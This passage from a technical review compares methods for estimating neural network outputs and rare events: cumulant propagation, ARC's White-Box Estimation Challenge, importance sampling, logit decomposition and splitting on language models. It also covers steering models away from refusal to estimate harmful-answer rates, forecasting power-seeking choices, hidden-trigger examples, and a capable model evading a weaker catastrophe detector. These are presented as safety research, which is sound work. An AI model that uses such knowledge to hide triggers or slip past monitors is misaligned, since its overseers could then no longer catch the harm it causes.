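The factorised version and a variant that also tracks part of the next order of cumulants performed best. With two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match their accuracy. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of 10.

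The error fell with width almost exactly as the theory predicts, in proportion to 1/n^K for wide networks. The algorithm did badly on narrow networks, where raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. The error also grew with depth, roughly in proportion to L^K for L hidden layers, as Wu and colleagues had conjectured. Sampling's error, in the same units, doesn't depend on depth, which is why the algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks quickly down the table. Networks with GELU or tanh activation functions gave similar results.

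Without the two corrections for repeated neurons, the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling at width 256.

All these comparisons count operations, and in practice the algorithm is slower than the counts suggest. A third-order cumulant is the same whatever the order of its three neurons, so an efficient program would calculate it only once. The test program calculated the duplicates, but Wu and colleagues left them out of the count. For the basic version with K = 4, the program's weight-matrix steps performed about six times as many operations as were counted. Most of the running time went into a small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code. In running time on a graphics processor, the algorithm still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it often lost to sampling in other cases. Wu and colleagues expect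 that a better implementation would remove most of the difference.

### Rare events in random networks

The same algorithm can estimate a probability if the last activation function is a step that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues tried this on 205 random networks of width 256, each with three layers of ReLUs before the step. They used the factorised algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much computation as sampling with N = 5,695 runs.

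For events with probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, around one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. Sampling's typical error at these probabilities is ten times the true value, and reducing it to 30% would take about 6.3 million runs, more than 1,000 times N. The algorithm was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For even rarer events, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

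Two of the alternatives used the 5,695 runs to estimate the cumulants of the step's input and calculated the probability from them. Adding the third cumulant to the mean and variance made the probability estimate more accurate, and calculating all three by cumulant propagation made it more accurate still. So the algorithm gained both from using a non-Gaussian approximation and from calculating the third cumulant more precisely than was possible from the samples.

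These rare events are favourable to the algorithm. The step's input is a randomly weighted sum of 256 activations, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian, and the event is an unusually large value. A random network is very unlikely to contain a mechanism like the hidden trigger, which depends on one exact combination of activations, so this test can't show how the algorithm would handle one.

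### The challenge of 2026

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these results. Competitors write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average of each output over standard Gaussian inputs. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but said it wanted whichever method performed best.

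AIcrowd gives each program a fixed budget of operations and counts how many it uses. A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and lower scores are better. Shares below 10% count as 10%, so using less than that does not improve the score.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 opened in June with $50,000 in prizes and kept the same width but used 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget was enough to run such a network about 65,000 times. Sampling with all of those runs gives a squared error of about 650 billionths. Using a tenth of them makes the error ten times as large but the score's multiplier ten times as small, so plain sampling scores about 650 billionths either way.

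Sampling won Phase 1. AIcrowd's own summary is that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, and James Henry, a competitor, came to the same conclusion in *A technique census of Phase 1*, which catalogues the published entries and their results. These are some of them, with the errors and scores in billionths:

| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 63,000 | 6,300 |
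| Covariance propagation with fitted corrections | 5,900 | 1,800 |
| Third-order propagation with simplified fourth-order terms | 2,700 | 1,650 |
| Plain sampling | 650 | 650 |
| Sampling combined with covariance propagation | 2,600 | 290 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a correction from cumulants | 190 | 91 |
| Leading entry (method unpublished) | 36 | 18 |

The figures for plain sampling assume that it uses the whole budget. The score for covariance propagation is the error multiplied by 0.1.

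These networks have no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The best published samplers used this property to average over the input's length with an exact formula, and sampled only its direction. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, which a mathematical construction spreads very evenly over the sphere. In one team's tests, these directions cut the squared error to about a third of what random inputs gave. The teams also saved computation by skipping neurons that were almost never on.

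The scoring rule makes covariance propagation look worse than it is. By Wu and colleagues' operation count, the method needs only about 1.4% of the budget, but it is scored as if it used 10%. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (Henry, as jamesrahenry, 2026) compared a basic moment method with plain sampling at equal computation. At the Phase 1 size, the two were about even, with a ratio of median errors of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). At a depth of 12 layers, the moment method beat sampling at every width tested. The depth at which sampling overtook it rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

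The moment method has no good way to use the remaining 98.6% of the budget. A sampler can use it by running the network more often, but a moment method has to move to a higher order, and by the same operation count, K = 3 would need almost twice the whole budget at this depth.

### Why the estimates drift

Even with enough computation, third-order propagation would have gained little. The competitor hyojun_kwon ran ARC's own code at several depths for a *Phase 1 write-up* and compared the errors for K = 2 and K = 3 at width 256:

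| Hidden layers | How many times smaller the error is with K = 3 than with K = 2 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 46 |
| 8 | 55 |
| 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 1.3 |

Over three successive doublings of the depth, the error for K = 3 grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. The last factor is larger than 8, which is what growth proportional to L³ would give. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with 61.5 gigabytes, and at 32 layers on one with 122 gigabytes.

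The cause is a gradual drift in the estimated means. In the deep layers of a random ReLU network, most neurons are either on for nearly all inputs or off for nearly all of them. One team found that only about 66 of 256 neurons had a mean input within two standard deviations of zero. A neuron that is always on passes an error in its mean to the next layer unchanged, while one that is always off removes it. If half the neurons are on, half of the total squared error survives. The next weight matrix then doubles it on average, because the weights have variance 2/n. An error made in an early layer therefore stays about the same size, and each layer adds a new one.

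Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, measured the effect by comparing covariance propagation with the true means and covariances, which came from at least 100 million runs of each network. When he gave the last layer the true values for the layer before, the squared error was 1,160 billionths. When the calculation ran through all 32 layers from the start, the error was 52 times as large. He then reset one part of the calculation to its true value after every layer:

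| Reset after every layer | Final squared error (billionths) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 |
| Means | 1,640 |
| Variances | 180,000 |
| All variances and covariances | 100,000 |

Correcting the means removes nearly all the drift. Correcting the variances or covariances makes the result worse, because their errors happen to cancel part of the error in the means.

This also explains why more accurate formulas for a single layer often don't reduce the final error. Henry used the true third and fourth cumulants to correct the mean after each ReLU, which reduced the error of one step from 2,700 to 15 billionths. But when he applied similar corrections throughout the network, the final error rose from 63,000 to 88,000. In hyojun_kwon's tests, a learned formula that was 40% more accurate for one layer made the final error more than 100 times as large when applied repeatedly.

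Henry got better results by fitting the corrections to the errors that build up as the calculation runs. He fitted 16 coefficients for each layer on 40 networks, one layer at a time, with the earlier corrections already in place. On 56 networks not used in the design, this reduced the error from 75,500 to 8,130 billionths. The method still relies on sampling, because the corrections use cumulants estimated from 4,096 runs of the network. Another competitor found a much simpler fix, multiplying the estimated means by 0.992, which cuts the error to about a third. Other competitors later found almost the same number, but nobody has derived it from theory.

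### Combining moments with samples

An inaccurate moment estimate can still improve a sampler. Suppose that in a batch of random inputs, the layer-6 activations are slightly higher on average than their true mean. The average output will probably be off too, by an amount that can be estimated from how the outputs vary with those activations. Subtracting this amount removes some of the sampling noise. Statisticians call the layer-6 activations a control variate. The sampler has already calculated them, but the correction also requires their true mean, which covariance propagation can approximate.

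The choice of layer involves a trade-off. The first layer's true mean is known exactly, but its activations predict the final output poorly, so the variance falls by a factor of only about 1.2. The exact mean of the second-to-last layer would reduce the variance by a factor of 110, but by that layer the estimated mean has drifted so far that using it is worse than plain sampling. For hyojun_kwon, layers 5 to 8 worked best and reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4.

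Team Puffi used a similar correction with its evenly spread inputs, taking the means from a cumulant calculation for the first part of the network. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The team also entered a method based on Wu and colleagues' algorithm, with an approximation for the fourth-order cumulants that takes less compute. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports that this method didn't score well. On 30 new networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order propagation but about eight times that of the team's evenly spread inputs.

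These hybrids lose an advantage of plain sampling, whose estimates are correct on average for any network. If the moment method's mean is wrong, the correction adds a bias that more samples won't remove.

### What the Phase 1 evidence leaves out

The census covers only teams that chose to publish, and prizes for the best scores gave competitors a reason to keep their methods secret. One competitor looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without a description. Some teams also deliberately left parts of their method out of their write-ups. Henry prepared the census with the help of a language model and invited the other competitors to correct it.

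The largest gap is the lack of published methods for the leading entries. When AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard in August, the two best entries disappeared from it, and nobody had published a method that could explain their accuracy. The method behind the new leader, which had a squared error of 36 billionths, was also unpublished. Henry thinks it probably uses carefully chosen inputs, but this is a guess based on its computation and accuracy.

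The public scores could also be misleading, because competitors could fit their programs to the 50 public test networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers allowed such fitting, but planned to decide the prizes using new networks, where it wouldn't help.

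Phase 1 gives good evidence about why the published moment methods failed at this size, but much weaker evidence about what the best possible method would be.

### A wider and shallower network

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on this ratio. The new budget again allowed about 65,000 runs.

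A competitor working alone reached about tenth place on the public leaderboard with third-order propagation. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published the full method in September, along with 25 ideas that had failed. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code under the competitor's direction. The main steps were as follows, again in billionths:

| Version | Squared error | Share of budget | Score |
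|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's covariance propagation | 3,930 | 2.4%, counted as 10% | 393 |
| Third-order propagation, rearranged | 44.6 | 50% | 22.2 |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 22.6 | 49% | 11.1 |
| With compressed third-order cumulants | 21.5 | 37% | 7.9 |
| With faster matrix multiplication | 21.3 | 25% | 5.4 |

Plain sampling would score about 1,200 on these networks, more than 200 times the final version's score.

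Wu and colleagues' factorised algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Every ReLU layer creates new third-order cumulants, and the algorithm has to carry them through all the remaining layers. 504aldo first found an equivalent calculation with fewer matrix multiplications. A later step compresses the older cumulants, which works because repeated multiplication by the weights concentrates them in fewer dimensions. After four layers, 384 of the 1,024 dimensions are enough to describe them. Discarding the older cumulants altogether saves more computation but makes the error at least six times as large.

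The fourth-order step halved the error with almost no extra computation. It replaces a large set of fourth-order terms with the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. 504aldo fitted these numbers on eight public networks and has no proven explanation for why the rule works. This makes the method less purely mechanistic than Wu and colleagues' algorithm, though varying the fitted numbers by 10% had only a small effect.

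The leaders were slightly more accurate, with errors of 17 to 20 billionths, and used about 15% of the budget. Their methods were unknown in September. All these scores were on the public leaderboard while Phase 2 was still open, and the prize ranking depends on a separate run with new networks.

Together, the results of the two phases fit the theory fairly well, though both phases used random weights. Cumulant propagation far outperforms sampling when the network is wide compared with its depth, but this advantage disappears as the depth grows.

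### Networks that someone has trained

Some studies have tested covariance propagation on trained networks, mostly to find out how uncertainty in the input affects a prediction. Wright and colleagues used it to calculate the output distributions of trained networks and to train Bayesian networks, which have a distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value. Kuang and Lin measured accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. On random networks, their exact formulas gave a divergence up to a million times smaller than popular alternatives did. On a trained Bayesian network, the divergence was about a hundred times smaller than with a leading method that also avoids sampling.

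Those comparisons are with other approximations, not with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. They also measure accuracy over the whole output distribution, so an estimate can score well even if it is badly wrong about a one-in-a-million output.

The estimates can also be used to train a network. Ordinary training estimates the average loss from a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to lower it. A moment method can instead estimate the average loss over all inputs, and its formulas give the effect of each weight on that loss. Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers this way, using separate input statistics for each class of image.

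Wu and colleagues' own experiment is what they call *mechanistic distillation*. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between an output A of the teacher and the corresponding output B of the student:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate every term on the right if it treats the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. The baseline was ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps with a tuned learning rate.

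The student learned successfully from the estimates, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that training changes the student's weights, while the algorithm has guarantees only for random ones. Another is that the moment estimate, though it has no noise, can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors can add up. With random batches, the noise in the loss differs at every step and partly averages out.

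This is only a small demonstration. The teacher had random weights, the student had eight neurons per layer, and the task involved no rare failures. The main reason for wanting such training is to make a network avoid a dangerous event that never appears in the training examples, and the demonstration didn't test whether it can do this.

ARC has also studied small trained networks directly. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. One of them reads ten numbers in sequence and should give the position of the second largest. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters: 256 weights between the hidden neurons, 16 for reading the input and 160 for the output. Despite considerable effort, ARC's researchers haven't fully understood how it works. They believe they more or less fully understand some networks in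 the collection, the largest of which has 32 parameters.

Sampling easily estimates the same network's accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives a typical error of at most half a percentage point and takes only a few million multiplications per thousand lists.

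## Tests of rare-output estimates on language models

Sampling estimates a network's accuracy well because right and wrong answers are both common. To compare methods for estimating how often rare outputs occur, Wu and Hilton chose outputs that a small sample would nearly always miss, but that they could still count by running small networks billions of times.

### The common test

The tests used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that other researchers had trained on web text and computer code. Each transformer gives every token in its 48,262-token vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in these tests it always returns the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often it returns one chosen token, the target, when the input is random.

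The tests define random inputs using eight distributions of short texts, 21 to 34 tokens long. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another Spanish words and pieces of words, and another fragments of Python that always end in a colon. Each random token is independent of the others, so a Spanish text has roughly the right mix of words but no grammar.

To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) texts from each distribution and counted how often each token was the top output. For each network and distribution, they then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the network about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, plain sampling misses even a one-in-100,000 token 52% of the time. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a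 final test, which gave similar results.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution, under which the rare event is common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input. An input x with probability p(x) under the original distribution and r(x) under the new one gets the weight p(x)/r(x). The estimate is the average weight over all sampled inputs, counting inputs that don't produce the event as zero.

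Suppose the inputs are the 20 independent activations of the original hidden trigger, which fires only if all are +1. If we make each one +1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the trigger fires in 12% of draws, and each of those draws gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, the true probability. A thousand draws give a typical error of 8.5%, while plain sampling would need about 145 million draws for the same accuracy.

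This is right on average for any new distribution that can produce every triggering input. The difficulty is finding a good one, and Wu and Hilton tried two ways:

- The *independent-token version* changes how often each token appears at each position. It runs the network on a batch of texts, uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's logit, makes those tokens more likely, and repeats.
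- The *random-walk version* favours whole texts that give the target a high logit. It starts from a random text and proposes replacing one token at a time. A standard rule, Metropolis–Hastings, decides whether to accept each change. This version can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two tokens that must be the same.

Both versions depend on a successful search. If the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero. If it finds only one of several kinds of triggering input, the estimate will usually be too low, and this can't be seen from the samples. It doesn't help much that the estimates are right on average, since plain sampling is too.

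For some networks, searching for inputs that produce a rare output is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for its probability.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) doesn't need to find a triggering input. It works with the 512 activations from which the network calculates its logits:

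1. Run the network on n random texts and record these activations each time.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and combining them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token come top. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of these n² combinations in which the target comes top.

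The 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the ground truth has samples. The program sorts the *a* values so that it can count the successes without checking every pair.

Splitting the hidden trigger's activations into two groups of ten illustrates the gain. In 10,000 runs, each group is all +1 about ten times. Pairing every sample of one group with every sample of the other gives 100 million combinations, and the trigger fires in about 100 of them, which is close to the true rate. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of producing even one firing.

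QLD relies on the presumption of independence. Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on one another. In both the doubled and the dead trigger, each group of ten looks like ten independent coin flips, so recombination gives about 2⁻²⁰ for both. Importance sampling would get both right if it varied the first nineteen activations and let the network compute the twentieth. More samples don't remove QLD's error from presuming independence. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more runs than the budget allowed, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling.

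The gain also depends on how much a and b each contribute to the event. If both contribute equally and are Gaussian, QLD needs roughly 1/√p runs for an event of probability p, or about 32,000 runs for a one-in-a-billion event. If only a matters, QLD needs a billion runs, the same as plain sampling.

### The first results

Because always answering "zero" gives a tiny squared error for rare events, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. It depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

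p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, every estimate x was replaced with axᶜ + b before scoring, where the constant b keeps the result above zero. The values of a, b and c were chosen separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss, leaving out the token being scored.

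They also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to interpret. The last column below converts this into a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong:

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single constant for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Gaussian fitted to the target's lead | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
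| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

The constant stands in for plain sampling, which almost always returns zero for these tokens. The Gaussian method uses samples to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates the tail probability from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The Gaussian method was barely better than the constant.

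Importance sampling beat both ways of extrapolating from activations, and all of them beat plain sampling. Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of five on the largest network. Wu and Hilton think the random walk did better on larger networks because combinations of tokens matter more there. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer network, the random walk's loss was 0.55 for one kind of word list and 2.30 for capitalised Python words, hardly better than the constant's 2.49.

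The budget applied to each token separately. This favours importance sampling, which needs a new search for every target token, while QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all of them.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a third approach, multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For the hidden trigger, the sum s must reach 20. It reaches 6 in 13% of cases, and 16% of those reach 10. Of the cases that reach each level, the shares that reach the next (12, 14, 16, 18 and 20) are 29%, 22%, 16%, 10% and 5%. The product of all seven probabilities is 2⁻²⁰, but a few hundred samples at each level are enough to estimate each one roughly.

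The samples at each level have to come from the cases that reached the previous level. The method keeps those cases, copies them until the population is back to full size, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that level.

Text can only change by whole tokens, which makes small random moves difficult. Parulekar and Liu therefore move points in the space of whitened activations. Their score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score is above zero. They start with 2,000 points and keep about the best 40% at each level. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels, with 900 proposed moves per point at each level.

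The method needs a distribution of activations to determine which moves are realistic. Parulekar and Liu treat the whitened coordinates as independent and give each a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This is the weak assumption, because splitting estimates the probability under that fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tails. Some of the points that splitting reaches may also not correspond to any text.

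The choice of tail can greatly affect the accuracy of the estimates. In a small test on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal texts, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a Gaussian, compared with 8% with the chosen Student-t distribution and none with still heavier tails. The choice hardly mattered on two other distributions.

### Why the ranking reversed

Parulekar and Liu object to the correction axᶜ + b because choosing its constants requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Their own scoring rule needs no correction. It adds up the cost of an error between the true probability q and the estimate p:

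∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much larger the loss is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. The loss is then multiplied by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error gives about the same loss for rare and less rare tokens. With α = 1.5 and ε close to zero, an estimate wrong by a factor m in either direction has a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), which is 3.0 for a factor of ten. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the rule is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 5.9 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and 992 for one 1,000 times too low.

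The average losses were as follows, with the better of the two importance sampling versions in each row:

| Scoring | Layers | Importance sampling | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

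Importance sampling was the best method in the earlier study but is now the worst. It often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and there is no longer a minimum value to replace those zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD program, which improved its results.

QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. This hurts its score when both kinds of error are penalized equally but helps when underestimates are penalized more. Splitting was less biased but occasionally gave an estimate that was far too low, and with α = 2 a few of those dominate its average. The appropriate scoring depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

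The scoring with α = 1.5 isn't completely neutral either. With the chosen ε, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion token gets a penalty of about 30, no more than an estimate 290 times too high would get. An estimate of zero for a one-in-100,000 token gets a penalty of about 3,400. The high averages for importance sampling therefore probably come mostly from the less rare tokens.

The ground truth is also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token is the top output only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every network with α = 1.5. On the four-layer network, splitting was much better than QLD for tokens that appeared 5 to 20 times (a loss of 19 against QLD's 95) but worse for those that appeared at least 2,000 times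 (31 against QLD's 10).

Repeating an estimate gives little idea of its error. In five runs on the same token, splitting and QLD each gave nearly the same answer every time, even when that answer was wrong by several orders of magnitude. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the error. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Parulekar and Liu describe it as a diagnostic rather than a certificate of safety.

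### From one token to a whole answer

A developer worried about a single token could block it. Dangerous behavior would more likely involve a long answer or a series of actions, in response to prompts that make sense. The test includes none of these, and its largest network has four layers. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal event can be more complicated than it sounds. For example, the event could be a second model answering "yes" when asked whether code written by the first contains a bug. But nobody has tried QLD or splitting on fitted activations at that scale.

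Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. The weights become erratic if the two models differ too much, so they also mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to it after the first few tokens.

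Tests on 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates. Those can change enormously with the wording of a request. For one abusive question, Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 after a harmless-looking rewording. Another model classified which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge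 that its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

Splitting can also work on text if it happens while the model is writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause many partly written answers at intervals, group them by how likely they seem to end badly, and divide the remaining work among the groups. Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted answers look risky. The method can continue 500 copies of the risky answers, with a total weight of 1%, and 500 of the others, with a total weight of 99%. The original model still generates every word, so the method doesn't rely on a fitted distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, and the method can still miss the event completely.

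Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, instead use extrapolation to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often the blend complies. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. They tested how well the method separates requests that the model obeys at least once in 100,000 answers from requests that it never obeys. It matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and did better than importance sampling. The straight line is only an empirical observation, and the test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are.

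### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

A developer who has tested only a thousand queries may also want to know how bad the worst of a million future queries will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. One of the standard cases of extreme value theory suggests that −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger n.

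For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The logarithm of Q has then shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, Q is about one in 460 for n = 10,000 and one in 60 for n = 100,000.

They tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests the behaviour was writing one particular harmful sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000:

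| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal curve fitted to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. When it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

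Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when answering multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions, would choose actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. They warn that these answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

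Angell and colleagues made similar predictions with their estimates for whole answers, and the predictions agreed well with the results on unseen queries. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Jones and colleagues forecast results for query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, assuming that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption matters because estimates can change substantially with the choice of prompt distribution, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports for 12 models, including two frontier models.

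Extrapolation also assumes that the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. This assumption fails for a password like the one in the example of three rare conditions. If the password appears in one query in a million and affects no other queries, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the forecast will be the same as if the password didn't exist.

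## Which guarantee helps against rare dangerous behaviour?

Test queries would almost certainly miss a trigger like that password, so a developer has to examine the network itself to find one. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether to pursue proofs or estimates.

### Catastrophe detectors

A proof and an estimate both need a precise definition of the bad event. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. If C is also a neural network, M followed by C is one larger network, and its average output is the probability that C flags an action. A sound method can try to prove that the output is always 0, and a moment method can try to estimate its average.

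Nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector, C. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one, M. The weaker system would get more time, could question M about each part of its plan and run its own experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand. Running C on every output M produces in use and blocking whatever it flags might be too expensive, and in an emergency the blocking could itself be catastrophic.

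If M is much more capable than C, some harmful actions will get past C. This is less of a problem if C has at least a small chance of catching each one. If it catches one in a million, the flagged rate is still above zero, at a millionth of the true rate. But there may be a kind of catastrophe that C never catches. If M can identify such catastrophes, it can cause harm even when every proof and estimate about C's output indicates no harm.

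### What only a proof can do

A sound bound can rule out a dangerous behaviour, which even a very low estimate of its probability can't do. This difference matters most when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker who knows the one input in a trillion on which a model fails can make it fail every time. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) argues that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be impossible.

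Sound bounds also have the advantage of staying valid when a network is trained to lower them. Suppose that, for every possible network, a method gives an upper bound U on the failure probability p. If training lowers U to one in a million, then p is at most one in a million, no matter how training lowered U, although the bound may be loose. Training can still exploit mistakes in the detector C, because the bound covers only what C flags.

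In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

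### Can anyone write down what harm is?

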